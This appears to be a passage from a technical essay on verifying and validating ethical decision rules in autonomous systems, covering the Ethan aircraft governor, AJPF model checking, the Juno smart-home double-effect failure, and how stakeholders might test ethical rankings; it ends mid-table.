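Lindner and colleagues illustrate the differences with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large man in front of it. Utilitarianism permits both actions. The principle of double effect permits pulling the lever but not pushing the man, because pushing is bad in itself and the man's death is the means of saving the others. The Asimovian principle forbids every option, including doing nothing.

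All the options tie under Ethan's order because each violates "do not hit people" once, whether one person dies or five, and whether the death is a side effect or a means. Lindner and colleagues say the approach looks deontological but evaluates plans by their consequences, regardless of whether the agent uses harm to reach its goal.

However, adopting one of these principles might not improve a fallback governor. In the Fuel Low scenario, landing among people avoids damaging infrastructure, and landing on the road avoids the people. The Asimovian principle would therefore forbid all three landings, leaving the aircraft in the same position as a strict veto would.

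The principle of double effect can also go wrong. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that had to deal with a fire in the dark. Its designers gave the safety of the occupants a utility of 10 and having the lights on a utility of −1, because the lights use electricity. They expected the house to turn on the lights and start an evacuation. But people needed the lights to find their way out, which made a small harm the means to a good result. The principle forbids this, so the house did not attempt the evacuation. Ethan's order could rank leaving people in a fire as worse than wasting electricity, and the house would then turn on the lights.

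The principles also differ in how much computation they need. An engineer can check deontology by looking at each action once. For the co-NP-complete principles, every known method can take exponentially longer as the plan grows. The do-no-harm test requires working out what would have happened without each possible combination of actions, and the number of combinations rises from 8 for a plan of three actions to more than a million for a plan of 20. An emergency manoeuvre usually has few steps, so the computation may be manageable.

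Utilitarianism and the Asimovian principle are harder to check because the agent has to consider every other plan it could have followed, not just parts of the plan it is judging. This makes the check as hard as planning itself. Like Ethan, these definitions also assume that each plan has a known outcome, as Kolker and colleagues pointed out in 2025.

Ethan itself needs only a few counts to compare the plans, because the planner has already predicted the harms and the agent considers only the plans on its list.

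## Model checking the agent's choices

A person can apply the plan order to three plans by hand, but an aircraft has to apply it whenever ordinary plans fail, in whatever situation its sensors detect. Dennis and colleagues used the model checker AJPF to check Ethan's choices in the Erratic Intruder scenario for every way the intruder could behave.

### How AJPF runs the agent

The Ethan program runs in an interpreter written in Java, which itself runs on Java Pathfinder (JPF), a virtual machine for checking Java programs. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) explains that JPF keeps backtrack points, places in the execution where more than one thing could happen next. JPF follows one possibility, then returns to the backtrack point and follows another.

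Engineers build these interpreters from a common toolkit, which stores beliefs, goals and intentions in the same way for every agent language. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes an abstraction layer between the language and the model checker. This layer lets AJPF look up what an agent believes at any point in a run.

The outside world is another Java program, which the engineers write for the verification. This environment supplies the different perceptions that AJPF explores. In the Erratic Intruder scenario, the search goes roughly as follows:

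1. The aircraft is cruising. The environment either reports an intruder or doesn't.
2. If there is no intruder, the agent keeps cruising. AJPF has already seen this state, so it abandons the branch and backtracks.
3. If there is an intruder, the agent turns right, waits and checks again. If the intruder has gone, the agent returns to cruising, and AJPF backtracks again.
4. If the intruder is still there, the agent calls the planner and tries the new plans one at a time. After each plan, the intruder may have gone or may still be approaching.

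*Model Checking AORTA* (2015), which applies AJPF to agents that work in organisations, uses the term "state matching" for recognising repeated states. State matching keeps the search finite even though the flight has no fixed length.

AJPF checks the property as it searches. It runs a small automaton alongside the program, and the automaton reaches an accepting state if the program breaks the property. Any path that leads to such a state is a counterexample.

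### What Ethan needed for the proof

AJPF's property language can refer to an agent's beliefs, but it has no vocabulary for ethics. Dennis and colleagues therefore made Ethan record four kinds of information as beliefs:

- **applicable(P):** plan P currently applies.
- **already_tried(P):** the agent has tried plan P for this goal.
- **ethics_of(P, φ):** plan P violates concern φ.
- **concern(φ):** the plan that the agent has just selected violates φ.

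They also added rules for drawing conclusions from these beliefs. A plan is untried if it is applicable and the agent has not tried it. The statement others_violate(L) is true if every untried plan violates at least one concern in the list L.

Dennis and colleagues disliked this solution because beliefs and rules that exist only for the proof can affect how the program runs. For example, if a plan's trigger or guard included concern(φ), recording that belief would change the agent's behaviour. They could have extended AJPF's property language instead, but considered this outside the scope of their work.

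Removing the extra beliefs before flight would create another problem, because the aircraft would run a slightly different program from the one AJPF checked. A builder who leaves them in can search the code to confirm that no ordinary trigger or guard uses them.

The recording also has to be correct. If Ethan failed to record an untried plan's violations, that plan would seem harmless and the check would fail, raising a false alarm that an engineer would investigate. But if Ethan never recorded concern(φ), every property below would hold whatever the agent chose, because no selected plan would appear to violate anything. A missing applicable(P) could also make the check pass wrongly, by hiding a better plan.

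### The four properties

The planner in this scenario offers three plans. Turning left violates φ₁, an emergency landing violates φ₂, φ₃ and φ₄, and returning to base violates φ₄. Dennis and colleagues verified one property for each concern:

| If the selected plan violates | Every untried plan violates at least one of |
|---|---|
| φ₁, breaking the turn-right rule (rank 2) | φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄ |
| φ₂, breaking the 500-foot rule (rank 2) | φ₂, φ₃, φ₄ |
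| φ₃, hitting objects on the ground (rank 3) | φ₃, φ₄ |
| φ₄, hitting an aircraft (rank 4) | φ₄ |

In logical notation, the property for φ₁ is:

□(B concern(φ₁) ⇒ B others_violate([φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄]))

This means that whenever the agent believes its selected plan violates φ₁, it believes that every untried plan violates φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ or φ₄.

The environment could make the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so AJPF covered every pattern of success and failure among the plans. All four properties held. Each check explored 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds on a desktop computer with 4 GB of memory.

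Dennis and colleagues conclude that whenever the agent violates a concern, every other available plan violates one at least as grave. They add that "further similar properties" can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option. They later claim to be certain that it always will, but the four properties are too weak to support this without the further ones.

### What the four properties rule out

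Suppose a faulty agent turns left, then tries the emergency landing before returning to base. This breaks the plan order, because the landing violates φ₂ and φ₃ as well as φ₄. When the agent selects the landing, the only untried plan is returning to base, which violates φ₄. Because φ₄ is on the lists for φ₂, φ₃ and φ₄, all three properties hold and the faulty agent would pass verification in AJPF.

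Model checking would detect a different fault, in which the agent returns to base before trying a left turn. The selected plan would violate φ₄, while the untried left turn would violate only φ₁, so the property for φ₄ would fail.

There are six possible orders for the three plans. The table assumes that the intruder keeps approaching, so that the agent tries them all.

| Order of attempts | Properties that fail | Does the plan order allow it? |
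|---|---|---|
| Left, base, landing | None | Yes |
| Left, landing, base | None | No |
| Base, left, landing | φ₄ | No |
| Base, landing, left | φ₂, φ₃, φ₄ | No |
| Landing, left, base | φ₂, φ₃, φ₄ | No |
| Landing, base, left | φ₂, φ₃, φ₄ | No |

For these plans, the properties show only that the agent turns left before trying either of the other plans. The property for φ₄ alone shows this, since it fails whenever any of the other properties fails. The properties are weak because each requires only one sufficiently grave violation in every untried plan. If two plans share their gravest concern, the properties don't account for anything else that either plan violates.

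The property for φ₁ lists all four concerns, so it fails only if some untried plan violates none of them. The ordinary right turn is such a plan, so AJPF would find the fault if an agent turned left while the right turn was still applicable and untried. Checking this property comes closest to verifying that the agent breaks a rule only when it has no compliant plan left, although the check covers only the agent's own plans and the four listed concerns.

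The properties for φ₂ and φ₃ hold vacuously for the correct agent. The emergency landing is the only plan that violates either concern, and the agent tries it last. By then it has no untried plans to compare the landing with, so any claim about "every untried plan" is true. If an earlier plan succeeds, the agent never selects the landing. The property for φ₄ does require a comparison, because the landing is still untried when the agent returns to base.

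The vacuous properties for φ₂ and φ₃ are still useful because they would catch an agent that tried the landing first. But two of the four successful checks provide no evidence about how the correct agent compares plans. An engineer can detect this by using AJPF to verify that the agent never selects a plan violating φ₂ while another plan is untried. If that holds, the original property holds vacuously.

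The property for φ₂ would also be too strict with other plans. φ₁ and φ₂ have the same rank, but φ₁ is missing from the list for φ₂. If one plan violated only φ₁ and another violated only φ₂, they would tie and the agent could take either. If it first took the plan that violated φ₂, the property would fail even though the agent had followed the plan order.

### A property that separates the two agents

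The existing beliefs are enough to express a property that rejects the premature emergency landing:

□((B concern(φ₃) ∧ B concern(φ₄)) ⇒ B others_violate([φ₃]))

This property requires that if the selected plan violates both φ₃ and φ₄, every untried plan also violates φ₃. The faulty agent fails because it has not tried returning to base, which does not violate φ₃. The correct agent passes because it has no untried plans left when it selects the landing. Only the correct order of the planner's three plans satisfies both this property and the one for φ₄.

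The new property would not wrongly reject a correct agent even if the plans were annotated differently. φ₃ is the only concern of rank 3 and φ₄ the only one of rank 4, so a plan that violates both is less ethical than any plan that avoids φ₃, even one that violates φ₄.

A general property would cover every rank. For each untried plan and each rank k, if the untried plan violates fewer concerns of rank k than the selected plan, it must violate more concerns of some higher rank. This property holds exactly when no untried plan is more ethical than the selected one. Ethan would need further rules to count violations at each rank, and engineers should write them separately from the code that selects the plan. If both used the same faulty comparison, AJPF would not detect the error.

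The builder also needs a property that requires the agent to act. An agent that turned right once and then gave up would never select a plan with a violation, so it would satisfy every property so far. To rule out such an agent, AJPF could check that whenever the agent believes an intruder is approaching and a plan is untried, it eventually selects a plan.

### Checking the consequence engine

The Ethan check used one fixed set of annotations. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) checked a selection method against many sets of predicted outcomes. It rebuilt the simulation-based consequence engine of Winfield and colleagues. The rebuilt version keeps the actions with the least severe outcomes for humans, then narrows these to those best for the robot. The robot takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

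The first simulated world was a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot and two humans started along one side. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot could save a human by getting in the way.

AJPF verified that the robot always reached its goal, but could not verify that the humans never fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. The researchers then added signals from the environment that indicated when a human was in danger and when the robot had a safe path to that human. The signals did not affect the program, but they let AJPF verify, for each of the two humans, that the human never fell if the robot believed that they were in danger and that it had a safe path to them.

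This result partly reflects the layout of the grid. If both humans had been in danger and within reach, the robot would have had to leave one of them at risk. That never happened. The robot always began by moving to the same far corner, so the hole lay between it and human 2 whenever both humans moved towards the hole together.

The researchers exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, to find out how often a human would fall. Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2013) had developed the export in *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* to check models faster and to check a wider range of properties. PRISM calculated that human 1 never fell and that human 2 fell with probability 0.71875, so at least one human always survived, and both survived in about 28% of runs.

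PRISM's result was exact for the model, but the physical experiments had gone much worse. Small robots stood in for the humans, and the rescuing robot saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the cruder simulation, where the robot could cross the grid in one step. The simulated humans also moved at random, while the robots that represented them moved steadily towards the hole.

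The researchers also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. There are 16 combinations for one action and 65,536 for all four. Using AJPF, they verified that if the selected action put a human in the hole, so did every other action. If the selected action put the robot in the hole, every other action put the robot or a human in the hole, or involved a human in a collision.

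These properties have the same gap as Ethan's. Suppose one action puts a human in the hole, and another causes a collision with the human and then puts them in the hole. An engine that selected the second action would satisfy both properties, even though the collision was unnecessary. The actual engine avoids this by adding up the severity of the outcomes for humans, but the properties don't check that it does.

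### Checking a robot's governor by itself

In 2019, Bremner and colleagues verified the decision-making part of a working robot's ethical layer. Each task was a location the robot could move to, and its governor compared the tasks using Asimov's three laws of robotics: protect humans, obey them, and protect itself, in that order. The researchers chose these laws as a familiar test case without endorsing them as a suitable code of ethics.

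The researchers wrote the governor in Python and built a tool to translate its decision rules into a form that AJPF could run, so AJPF checked a model of the program rather than the program itself. They acknowledge that AJPF, used this way, still has difficulty with large searches and loses its main advantage, and they recommend building a model checker for Python.

For the check, the environment supplied every possible result of comparing the tasks. Under each law, one task could be better, the other could be better, or neither. Two of the three printed formulas contain slips, but the accompanying explanations describe these properties:

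- **Protecting humans:** no other task is better for the human than the selected one.
- **Obedience:** if another task is better for obeying the human, the selected one is better for the human's safety.
- **Self-protection:** if another task is safer for the robot, the selected one is better for obedience or for the human's safety.

These properties cover a case that Ethan's properties miss. If another task does better under one law, the selected task must do better under a higher one, so the governor cannot ignore the lower laws when tasks tie on the highest. The general property for Ethan's ranks follows the same pattern. These properties do not cover the extra rules about walking distance and waiting time, which the governor uses to break ties.

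| Tasks and assumptions | States | Time for each property |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, any comparison results | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three tasks, any comparison results | Search unfinished | Stopped after a week |
| Three tasks, consistent comparison results | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

The researchers also tried to verify that the governor eventually selects a task. With three tasks and unrestricted results, the check failed quickly, because the environment could return results in which task A was better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, leaving no best task for the governor to select. This was a false alarm, because real distances cannot form such a cycle.

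They therefore required the comparisons to be transitive, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is also better than C. With this restriction, AJPF verified that the governor always selects a task, and the search with three tasks became small enough to finish. The researchers supported this assumption about the governor's inputs with an informal proof, and suggested that a monitor could detect violations of such assumptions while the robot is running.

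They consider three tasks sufficient because the planner generates three when it intervenes. But in the experiments where the robot saved a human, the governor compared five tasks, three from the planner and two from the robot's ordinary controller. AJPF did not check the five-task case. The result probably extends to it because the governor compares tasks in pairs, but this needs a separate argument.

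### How the search grows

One extra task multiplied the number of states by about 1,400 and the time by more than 5,000. Two tasks form one pair, which has three possible results under each law and 27 under all three laws. Three tasks form three pairs, which have 27 combinations of results under each law and 19,683 under all three laws. Transitivity leaves 19 of the 27 combinations for each law, or 6,859 for all three laws. The governor's other inputs multiply these numbers again.

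Checking Ethan against every possible annotation would scale similarly. With n concerns, each plan has 2ⁿ possible annotations, so m plans have 2ⁿᵐ combinations.

| Concerns | Two plans | Three plans | Five plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 4,096 | about 1 million |
| 5 | 1,024 | 32,768 | about 34 million |
| 8 | 65,536 | about 17 million | about 1.1 trillion |

AJPF may visit several states for each combination of inputs. The check on the Erratic Intruder needed only 54 states because it used one of the 4,096 combinations. Dennis and colleagues left open how their approach would scale.

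Checking more properties also takes more time, because AJPF explores the whole state space again for each one (*Model Checking of vGOAL*, 2024). The three checks of the governor with three tasks took about 213 hours in total, or nearly nine days. Exporting the model to a conventional model checker can reduce the time needed, though AJPF still has to build the model.

A builder can avoid most of the growth in cases by checking plans in pairs, which Ethan's order allows. With eight concerns, this leaves 65,536 cases, however many plans the planner offers. This check covers only the comparison, so the builder must also show that the agent compares the right plans and keeps the best one.

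### Proving ethical rules as theorems

A theorem prover searches for a proof that a property follows from the program's specification, so it does not need to visit every state. Bonnet, Mermet and Simon (2017), in *Vérification formelle du respect de valeurs morales dans les SMA*, use this approach for agents whose moral rules conflict. They argue that the explosion in the number of states makes model checking difficult or impossible for complex multi-agent systems.

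Their method converts ranked moral rules into invariants, statements that must be true in every state. With two rules, the agent must satisfy:

1. The higher-ranked rule, whenever it applies.
2. The lower-ranked rule, whenever it applies and the higher-ranked one does not.
3. Both rules, whenever both apply and some option satisfies both.

In the simpler example, an agent controls one of two traffic lights at a crossroads. A rule of prudence requires its light to be orange or red while the other light is green or orange. A rule of urgency requires its light to always be green, because its road has priority traffic. If prudence ranks higher, the agent must show orange or red while the other light is green or orange, and green otherwise.

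In the other example, agent C has to explain to agent A why it cannot attend a meeting. C has four possible excuses: it is seeing A's wife, it is ill, A organises meetings badly, or it has crashed the car that agent B lent it. The first and third would hurt A. If kindness ranks above honesty, C must tell the truth when the real reason is illness or the crash, and otherwise must lie by giving one of those two excuses.

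C may therefore lie only when no honest and harmless answer exists. This guarantee is stronger than Ethan's because the specification lists every answer C can give.

Some statements are vacuous here too. In the meeting example, both rules always apply, so the invariant for cases where kindness does not apply is trivially true. Bonnet and colleagues notice this and remove the invariant.

The method also cannot choose the least bad plan when every plan breaks the highest-ranked rule. If all four excuses hurt A, no answer could satisfy the first invariant, so the proof would fail. Ethan's plan order would still rank the excuses by their other violations.

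Failure is harder to interpret with a theorem prover than with AJPF, which produces a path to the violation that an engineer can follow. If an automatic prover finds no proof, the property may be false, or it may be true but too difficult for the prover. Bonnet and colleagues divide the proof into small, independent parts to try to leave fewer true statements unproved. They derive the invariants for their two examples but do not report proving that a particular agent program satisfies them.

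They also criticise the 2015 work on the consequence engine for considering ethics only when the robot chooses between actions. Invariants can cover an agent's behaviour in general, such as its speed on an icy road. But invariants currently restrict each variable separately, so they cannot express a rule that lowers the speed limit as a car turns more sharply.

A builder could combine the two approaches. Suppose the agent goes through the untried plans one at a time and keeps the most ethical plan so far. A theorem prover could show that no plan the agent has examined is more ethical than the one it has kept. This is true after the first plan. It stays true when a new plan replaces the kept one, because any earlier plan more ethical than the new plan would also be more ethical than the plan just replaced, and no earlier plan was. The proof would work for any number of plans and concerns.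 AJPF could then check the code around the comparison, including whether the agent considers every untried plan.

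## Testing whether the ranking is the right one

A proof that an agent follows its ranking does not show that the ranking is right. Leaving out ties, there are 120 ways to order the five concerns in the Fuel Low scenario. The plan order works with any of them, and a model checker could prove that the agent follows whichever one its designers enter. If they ranked damaging infrastructure as worse than hitting people, the agent would land in the field with people in it.

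### Two kinds of property

In software engineering, verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification is the right one. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) say that before either can happen, someone must specify what the system should do in a particular circumstance. For ethical behaviour, they found it unclear who should supply that specification and in what form.

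*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* divides ethical properties in a similar way. An implementation property concerns whether the reasoning mechanism works, which usually means that the agent always takes the least unethical option according to its own theory. The check on the robot governor with Asimov's laws was of this kind, and Dennis and Fisher say that it did not validate whether the preferences matched anyone's values. A scenario property requires the agent to take a specified right action in a given situation. The situation can be as general as "there is a fire in the house" or as detailed as a software test.

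A model checker can check both implementation properties and scenario properties. The expected answer for an implementation property comes from the ranking, so checking it cannot show that the ranking is wrong, whereas the expected answer for a scenario property comes from somebody's judgement of the case.

### The reversed ranks

The mismatch between the text and the printed program in the 2013 paper by Dennis and colleagues makes a good test case, probably by accident. These are the two sets of ranks for the Brake Failure scenario:

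| Outcome to avoid | Rank in the text | Rank in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging own aircraft | 1 | 4 |
| Hitting airport hardware | 2 | 3 |
| Hitting people | 3 | 2 |
| Hitting a crewed aircraft | 4 | 1 |

The paper's definition treats higher ranks as worse, so with the program's numbers the agent would continue towards the crewed aircraft. That plan violates only rank 1, while the left turn violates ranks 4 and 3 and the right turn violates ranks 4 and 2. If the agent had to choose between the turns, it would turn right, towards the member of staff, to avoid the runway lights.

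Dennis and colleagues report that their agent turned left, so the printed numbers and the definition cannot both describe the program they ran. Reading 1 as the worst rank does not resolve the conflict, because it contradicts the result reported for the Erratic Intruder scenario. The listing for that scenario gives a collision with an aircraft rank 4 and a breach of the turn-right rule rank 2. If 1 were the worst rank, the agent would have returned to base first, but the researchers report that it turned left first. The most likely explanation is an error in a listing that the researchers had abridged for print.

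The best place to check the ranks is the source code in the public MCAPL repository, which holds the researchers' model checker and agent languages, including the ethical variant of Gwendolen. *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) lists this variant but doesn't document it, so anyone checking the ranks has to read the example programs. Even if the ranks in the current release are correct, they would not prove which ranks the researchers used in 2013.

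Even if the fault is only in print, a working program could contain a similar one, and a careless check would miss it. Suppose an engineer writes a tool that generates properties like those for the Erratic Intruder from the program's own table, so that each concern's list contains every concern of the same or a higher rank. With the reversed ranks, the list for hitting a crewed aircraft contains all four concerns. The agent selects the plan to continue straight on, and the property holds because both turns risk damaging the aircraft. The other three properties also hold, because damage to the aircraft has the highest number and so appears on every list. A stronger property, that no untried plan is more ethical than the selected one, would also hold if it used the same ranks.

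Now suppose that a second engineer ignores the table and starts from the runway. The aircraft should not continue towards a crewed aircraft while it has a way to turn off. In the notation of the earlier checks, with φ₄ for hitting a crewed aircraft, this is:

□(B concern(φ₄) ⇒ B others_violate([φ₄]))

The agent with reversed ranks breaks this property on its first choice, because neither turn violates φ₄. AJPF would return the path as a counterexample: the brakes fail, the planner sends three routes, and the agent selects the one straight ahead.

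Dennis and colleagues checked this formula in the Erratic Intruder scenario, where the printed ranks are in the right order, but their published results include no check of Brake Failure.

Ordinary language can hide the same mistake. Charisi and colleagues describe a German plan for driverless cars under which "property damage takes always precedence over personal injury". They evidently mean that a car should damage property rather than injure anyone, but a programmer could read the sentence as an instruction to protect property first.

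### Four landing sites

Dennis and Fisher illustrate a scenario check on a ranking with a version of Fuel Low. They add an empty field, where landing violates nothing, to the three earlier sites, and use the four formal concerns instead of the detailed list from 2013. Landing among people violates "do not harm people", and landing on the road or near the power lines violates "do not damage property". They use model checking to test the agent's choice for every combination of available sites. For instance, they check that it lands on the road only if no empty field is available.

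Four sites give 15 combinations, not counting the case with nowhere to land. Under the ranking as they state it, the agent should choose as follows:

| Available sites | Combinations | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| The empty field, with or without others | 8 | Empty field |
| The road, but no empty field or power lines | 2 | Road |
| The power lines, but no empty field or road | 2 | Power lines |
| The road and the power lines, but no empty field | 2 | Either |
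| Only the field with people | 1 | Field with people |

The fourth row is a tie because its concerns are coarser than those in the 2013 list. In that list, the power lines rank below the road because landing on them also risks hitting objects on the ground. Here, landing at either site violates the property concern once, so the ranking doesn't favor the road. If a program with these annotations always chose the road, the choice would come from something else, such as the order of the plans in its list. The description of the power-line site also mentions possible damage to other aircraft, which might have people inside, but the annotation records only property.

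The check covers the sites exhaustively but tests little of the ranking. None of its plans harms an animal or violates the concern about damage to the aircraft, so the choices depend only on whether harming people is ranked as worse than damaging property. The four concerns can be put in 24 strict orders, and the 12 that rank harming people as worse than damaging property would all give the same results in all 15 combinations. Four of those 12 rank harming an animal as worse than harming a person.

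The researchers supplied the expected answers and checked for "the behaviour we wanted to see". Few people would object to preferring an empty field, but for harder choices the test is only as good as the judgement of whoever supplies the answers.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

The people affected could instead approve the ranking. If the system states its values explicitly, they can read them and confirm that the values are theirs. Dennis and Fisher reject the argument that this approval would make the system correct by construction and further checks unnecessary. They cite Juno, the smart home that failed to evacuate its occupants from a fire in the dark.

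Juno's designers gave it a set of cause-and-effect rules. In words, the relevant ones are:

- The lights are on if the house turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave if the house attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave or if there is no danger in the house.

The utilities are −1 for having the lights on and 10 for people being safe. Three conditions of the principle of double effect matter here. No intended consequence may have negative utility, no negative consequence may be the means to a positive one, and the total utility of the consequences must be positive.

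To find out whether one thing is a means to another, the program switches the first off, leaves the rest of the model alone, and recalculates. If the second disappears, the first was a cause of it. With a fire at night, the house has four options:

| Option | Are people safe? | Total utility | Why the principle forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | No | 0 | The total is not positive |
| Turn on the lights | No | −1 | The total is negative |
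| Attempt an evacuation | No, because they cannot see | 0 | The total is not positive |
| Do both | Yes | 9 | The lights are a means to safety |

The last option fails because, in the model, people cannot see when the lights are off, so they do not leave and are not safe. The house therefore has no permissible option. In daylight people can see without the lights, so a fire drill at noon would not have exposed the fault. The scenario property that Dennis and Fisher tried to verify covers both cases because it requires an evacuation whenever there is a fire, whatever the time of day or other background facts.

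The researchers who built Juno disagreed about how to repair it. By 2024 Dennis and Fisher were coming to think that using electricity should be modelled as a separate consequence of having the lights on. The lights would then have a utility of 0 and the electricity use −1. If the electricity use were switched off in the model while the lights stayed on, people could still see, so nothing with negative utility would be a means to their safety. The total utility would still be 9.

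The repair would remove another obstacle. The printed model lists the lights being on as an intended consequence and gives it a negative utility, which violates the condition on intended consequences. With a utility of 0, it would meet that condition as the paper words it, but not the printed formula, which requires a utility above 0.

People would disagree about this repair because it changes only the description, while the house does the same things and uses the same electricity. A designer could similarly excuse pushing the man in front of the trolley by treating his body as the means of stopping it and his death as a further consequence. If redescribing a forbidden act can make it permitted, the principle gives little protection against a designer who wants a particular answer.

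Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, met the same difficulty with a military drone. A missile is heading for a supply shed near civilians. The drone can fly into the missile's path and be destroyed, or continue its mission to destroy the launcher, which threatens an important factory. Their version of double effect forbids the drone to save the civilians, because its own destruction would be the means of saving them. They ask whether people shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at risk. Most people who approved the principle "never use harm as a means" would be thinking of harm to people, and be surprised to learn that it protected the drone.

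### What people agree to when they sign off

Each part of the smart home's model looks reasonable. Electricity has a cost, safety matters far more, and doing harm as a means to a good end is suspect. The failure appears only when someone works out what these statements imply together. Dennis and Fisher argue that many people could miss it, particularly if they are not trained to follow the logical consequences of such systems, and admit that they had not fully understood the conditions themselves. A plain English translation would make the model easier to approve, but it would not make the failure much easier to see.

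Ethan's ranking is simpler, but approving it carries a similar risk. Someone may agree that hitting people is worse than hitting runway lights without agreeing that the aircraft should turn towards 20 people instead of one worker to spare a light. That turn follows from how the plan order counts violations, which is not stated in the ranking. A reader also cannot tell from a list of numbers whether 4 is the best rank or the worst.

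People should therefore approve choices as well as rankings. Charisi and colleagues suggest that a care robot could guide its user's preferences by explaining what would happen in different situations. Before an aircraft flies, its designers could similarly show people what it would do on the runway with no brakes and ask whether they accept it. This is still a form of sign-off, but people could picture the conduct they were approving.

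### Whose ranking to use

Charisi and colleagues identify three groups with an interest in the answer: manufacturers, users, and regulators (grouped with insurers). Regulators have the strongest case where a machine can injure strangers. The people under a drone's flight path did not buy it and have no say in its settings, so only a public body can represent them. A common ranking would also make different operators' aircraft behave more consistently.

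Manufacturers can claim to know best what their machine can do and how it fails. Charisi and colleagues would let them build in ethical codes that go further than the regulations without contradicting them. The argument for letting users decide is strongest when they bear the consequences. The person receiving care should decide how much privacy to give up for a quicker response from a care robot, because a regulator's answer would suit some people badly.

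These claims are compatible if they apply to different decisions. Charisi and colleagues sketch a system that uses a fixed policy for choices that could kill someone and learns its owner's preferences about personal autonomy. The owner of an unmanned aircraft would have little to decide under this arrangement, because nearly every concern on Ethan's lists involves risks to other people or their property. The main exception is damage to the aircraft itself.

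In *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues (2023) propose a framework in which each stakeholder can test the same system against a separate ethical model, without trying to settle whose values should prevail. Software generates test cases, runs them and gives each a pass or a fail. The stakeholder reviews a selection of these verdicts, and any disputed verdicts become examples for correcting the model. The process stops when the stakeholder agrees with the verdicts, even if the system is still failing some tests.

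In one example, an ambulance is approaching a driverless car. One possible model gives blocking the ambulance a value of −1, damaging another car −0.5 and hitting a person −2. The test allows a margin of error, ε, between the value of the ideal action and the value of the actual one. If the car blocks the ambulance to avoid scraping another vehicle, the gap is 0.5, so it fails only if ε is smaller than 0.5. If it blocks the ambulance to avoid killing a pedestrian, it passes. A stakeholder would have to approve the margin as well as the values.

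The best argument for separate models is that they keep disagreements visible. A single agreed ranking may reflect the views of whoever had most influence over it. Akintunde and colleagues particularly want to help people with little power over the design show where a system departs from what they consider important. They also intend the method for systems whose internal workings the stakeholder cannot inspect. Separate models can show a regulator who would object to a choice and why, but the aircraft can follow only one ranking at a time, so someone still has to decide. The framework is an initial proposal and has no results from real stakeholders.

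### Dilemmas without an agreed answer

People disagree about some choices no matter how carefully they are consulted. If nobody can say which output is correct, it seems impossible to write a specification that requires it.

Bonnemains and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a ranking can capture such cases. They describe ethics as mostly a process of thinking through each situation, and doubt that ethical considerations fit on a single scale. In their drone dilemma, the drone should protect the civilians under a utilitarian model that puts people above goods. Either option is acceptable under a deontological model. Under the doctrine of double effect, the drone may not protect the civilians, and whether it may attack the launcher depends on how the designer compares the harms with the benefits. The researchers conclude that a machine should consult several frameworks, and suggest that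 a machine that shares authority with a human operator could present the arguments for and against each option.

Their best point is that a ranking can make a contested choice look like a technical result. That is a good reason to label such choices as contested, but a weaker reason to do without a ranking, because an aircraft with no brakes cannot wait for an operator to read the arguments. If its designers don't rank the outcomes, the aircraft will still hit something that nobody chose.

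Dennis and Fisher accept that some dilemmas have no agreed answer, but argue that engineers can still specify the cases people agree on. For example, people who disagree about the trolley problem agree that a house should evacuate its occupants when it is on fire. In the disputed cases, engineers can separately check that the agent follows its chosen theory. But success in the agreed cases is limited evidence about the disputed ones, where the same ranking could give an answer that many people find abhorrent.

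Partial specifications can reduce that gap. When examples are scarce or stakeholders disagree, Akintunde and colleagues suggest metamorphic properties, which relate the results of two similar tests without specifying what either result should be. Suppose an aircraft low on fuel chooses the road over a field with one person in it. If more people walk into the field, the aircraft should not switch to it. People who disagree about how much infrastructure to risk to save a life can still accept this requirement.

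*Using AST to Identify Paths to Ethical Dilemmas* (Reuel, 2022) proposes avoiding dilemmas instead of solving them. It defines a dilemma as a situation in which every available action breaks at least one ethical rule, and uses adaptive stress testing (AST) to search a simulator for the most likely paths to one. The advantage is that people need to agree only on the rules, not on which one to sacrifice. If the search showed that most dilemmas on the runway began with a worn brake, better maintenance would do more good than a better ranking. Brakes would still fail sometimes, so the aircraft would still need the ranking, but less often.

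### A test procedure

The builder should collect scenarios before anyone assigns ranks. Reuel's method could help by finding the dilemmas the aircraft is most likely to meet. Reviewers, including people who would bear the risks, then say what the aircraft should do in each scenario. They should see descriptions of the outcomes without any numbers.

The wording of the scenarios can affect people's answers. Bonnemains and colleagues cite an experiment by Malle and others in which people judged a trolley-style decision differently depending on whether a human, a humanoid robot or a machine-like robot made it. The question must therefore be about a drone, since an answer about a human pilot may not carry over. Bonnemains and colleagues also criticise the Moral Machine website, which asks visitors whom a self-driving car should hit, for sorting the victims into categories such as old or young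 and athletic or obese. These categories suggest to visitors that the differences ought to matter.

If the reviewers agree, their answer becomes a scenario property. If they don't, the builder should record the dispute, test that case only with metamorphic properties, and have whoever is responsible for the policy choose openly. An engineer who has not seen the ranking should write the properties in terms of outcomes such as "hits a person". AJPF can then check each property for every combination of available plans, as in the test of the four landing sites.

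To find out whether the scenarios are demanding enough, the builder can put deliberate faults into the ranking and run the checks again. Software engineers call this mutation testing. Each fault should make at least one property fail. The table shows the agent's choice in the Brake Failure scenario with several faulty rankings, first with all three routes and then without the left turn:

| Ranking | All three routes | Without the left turn |
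|---|---|---|
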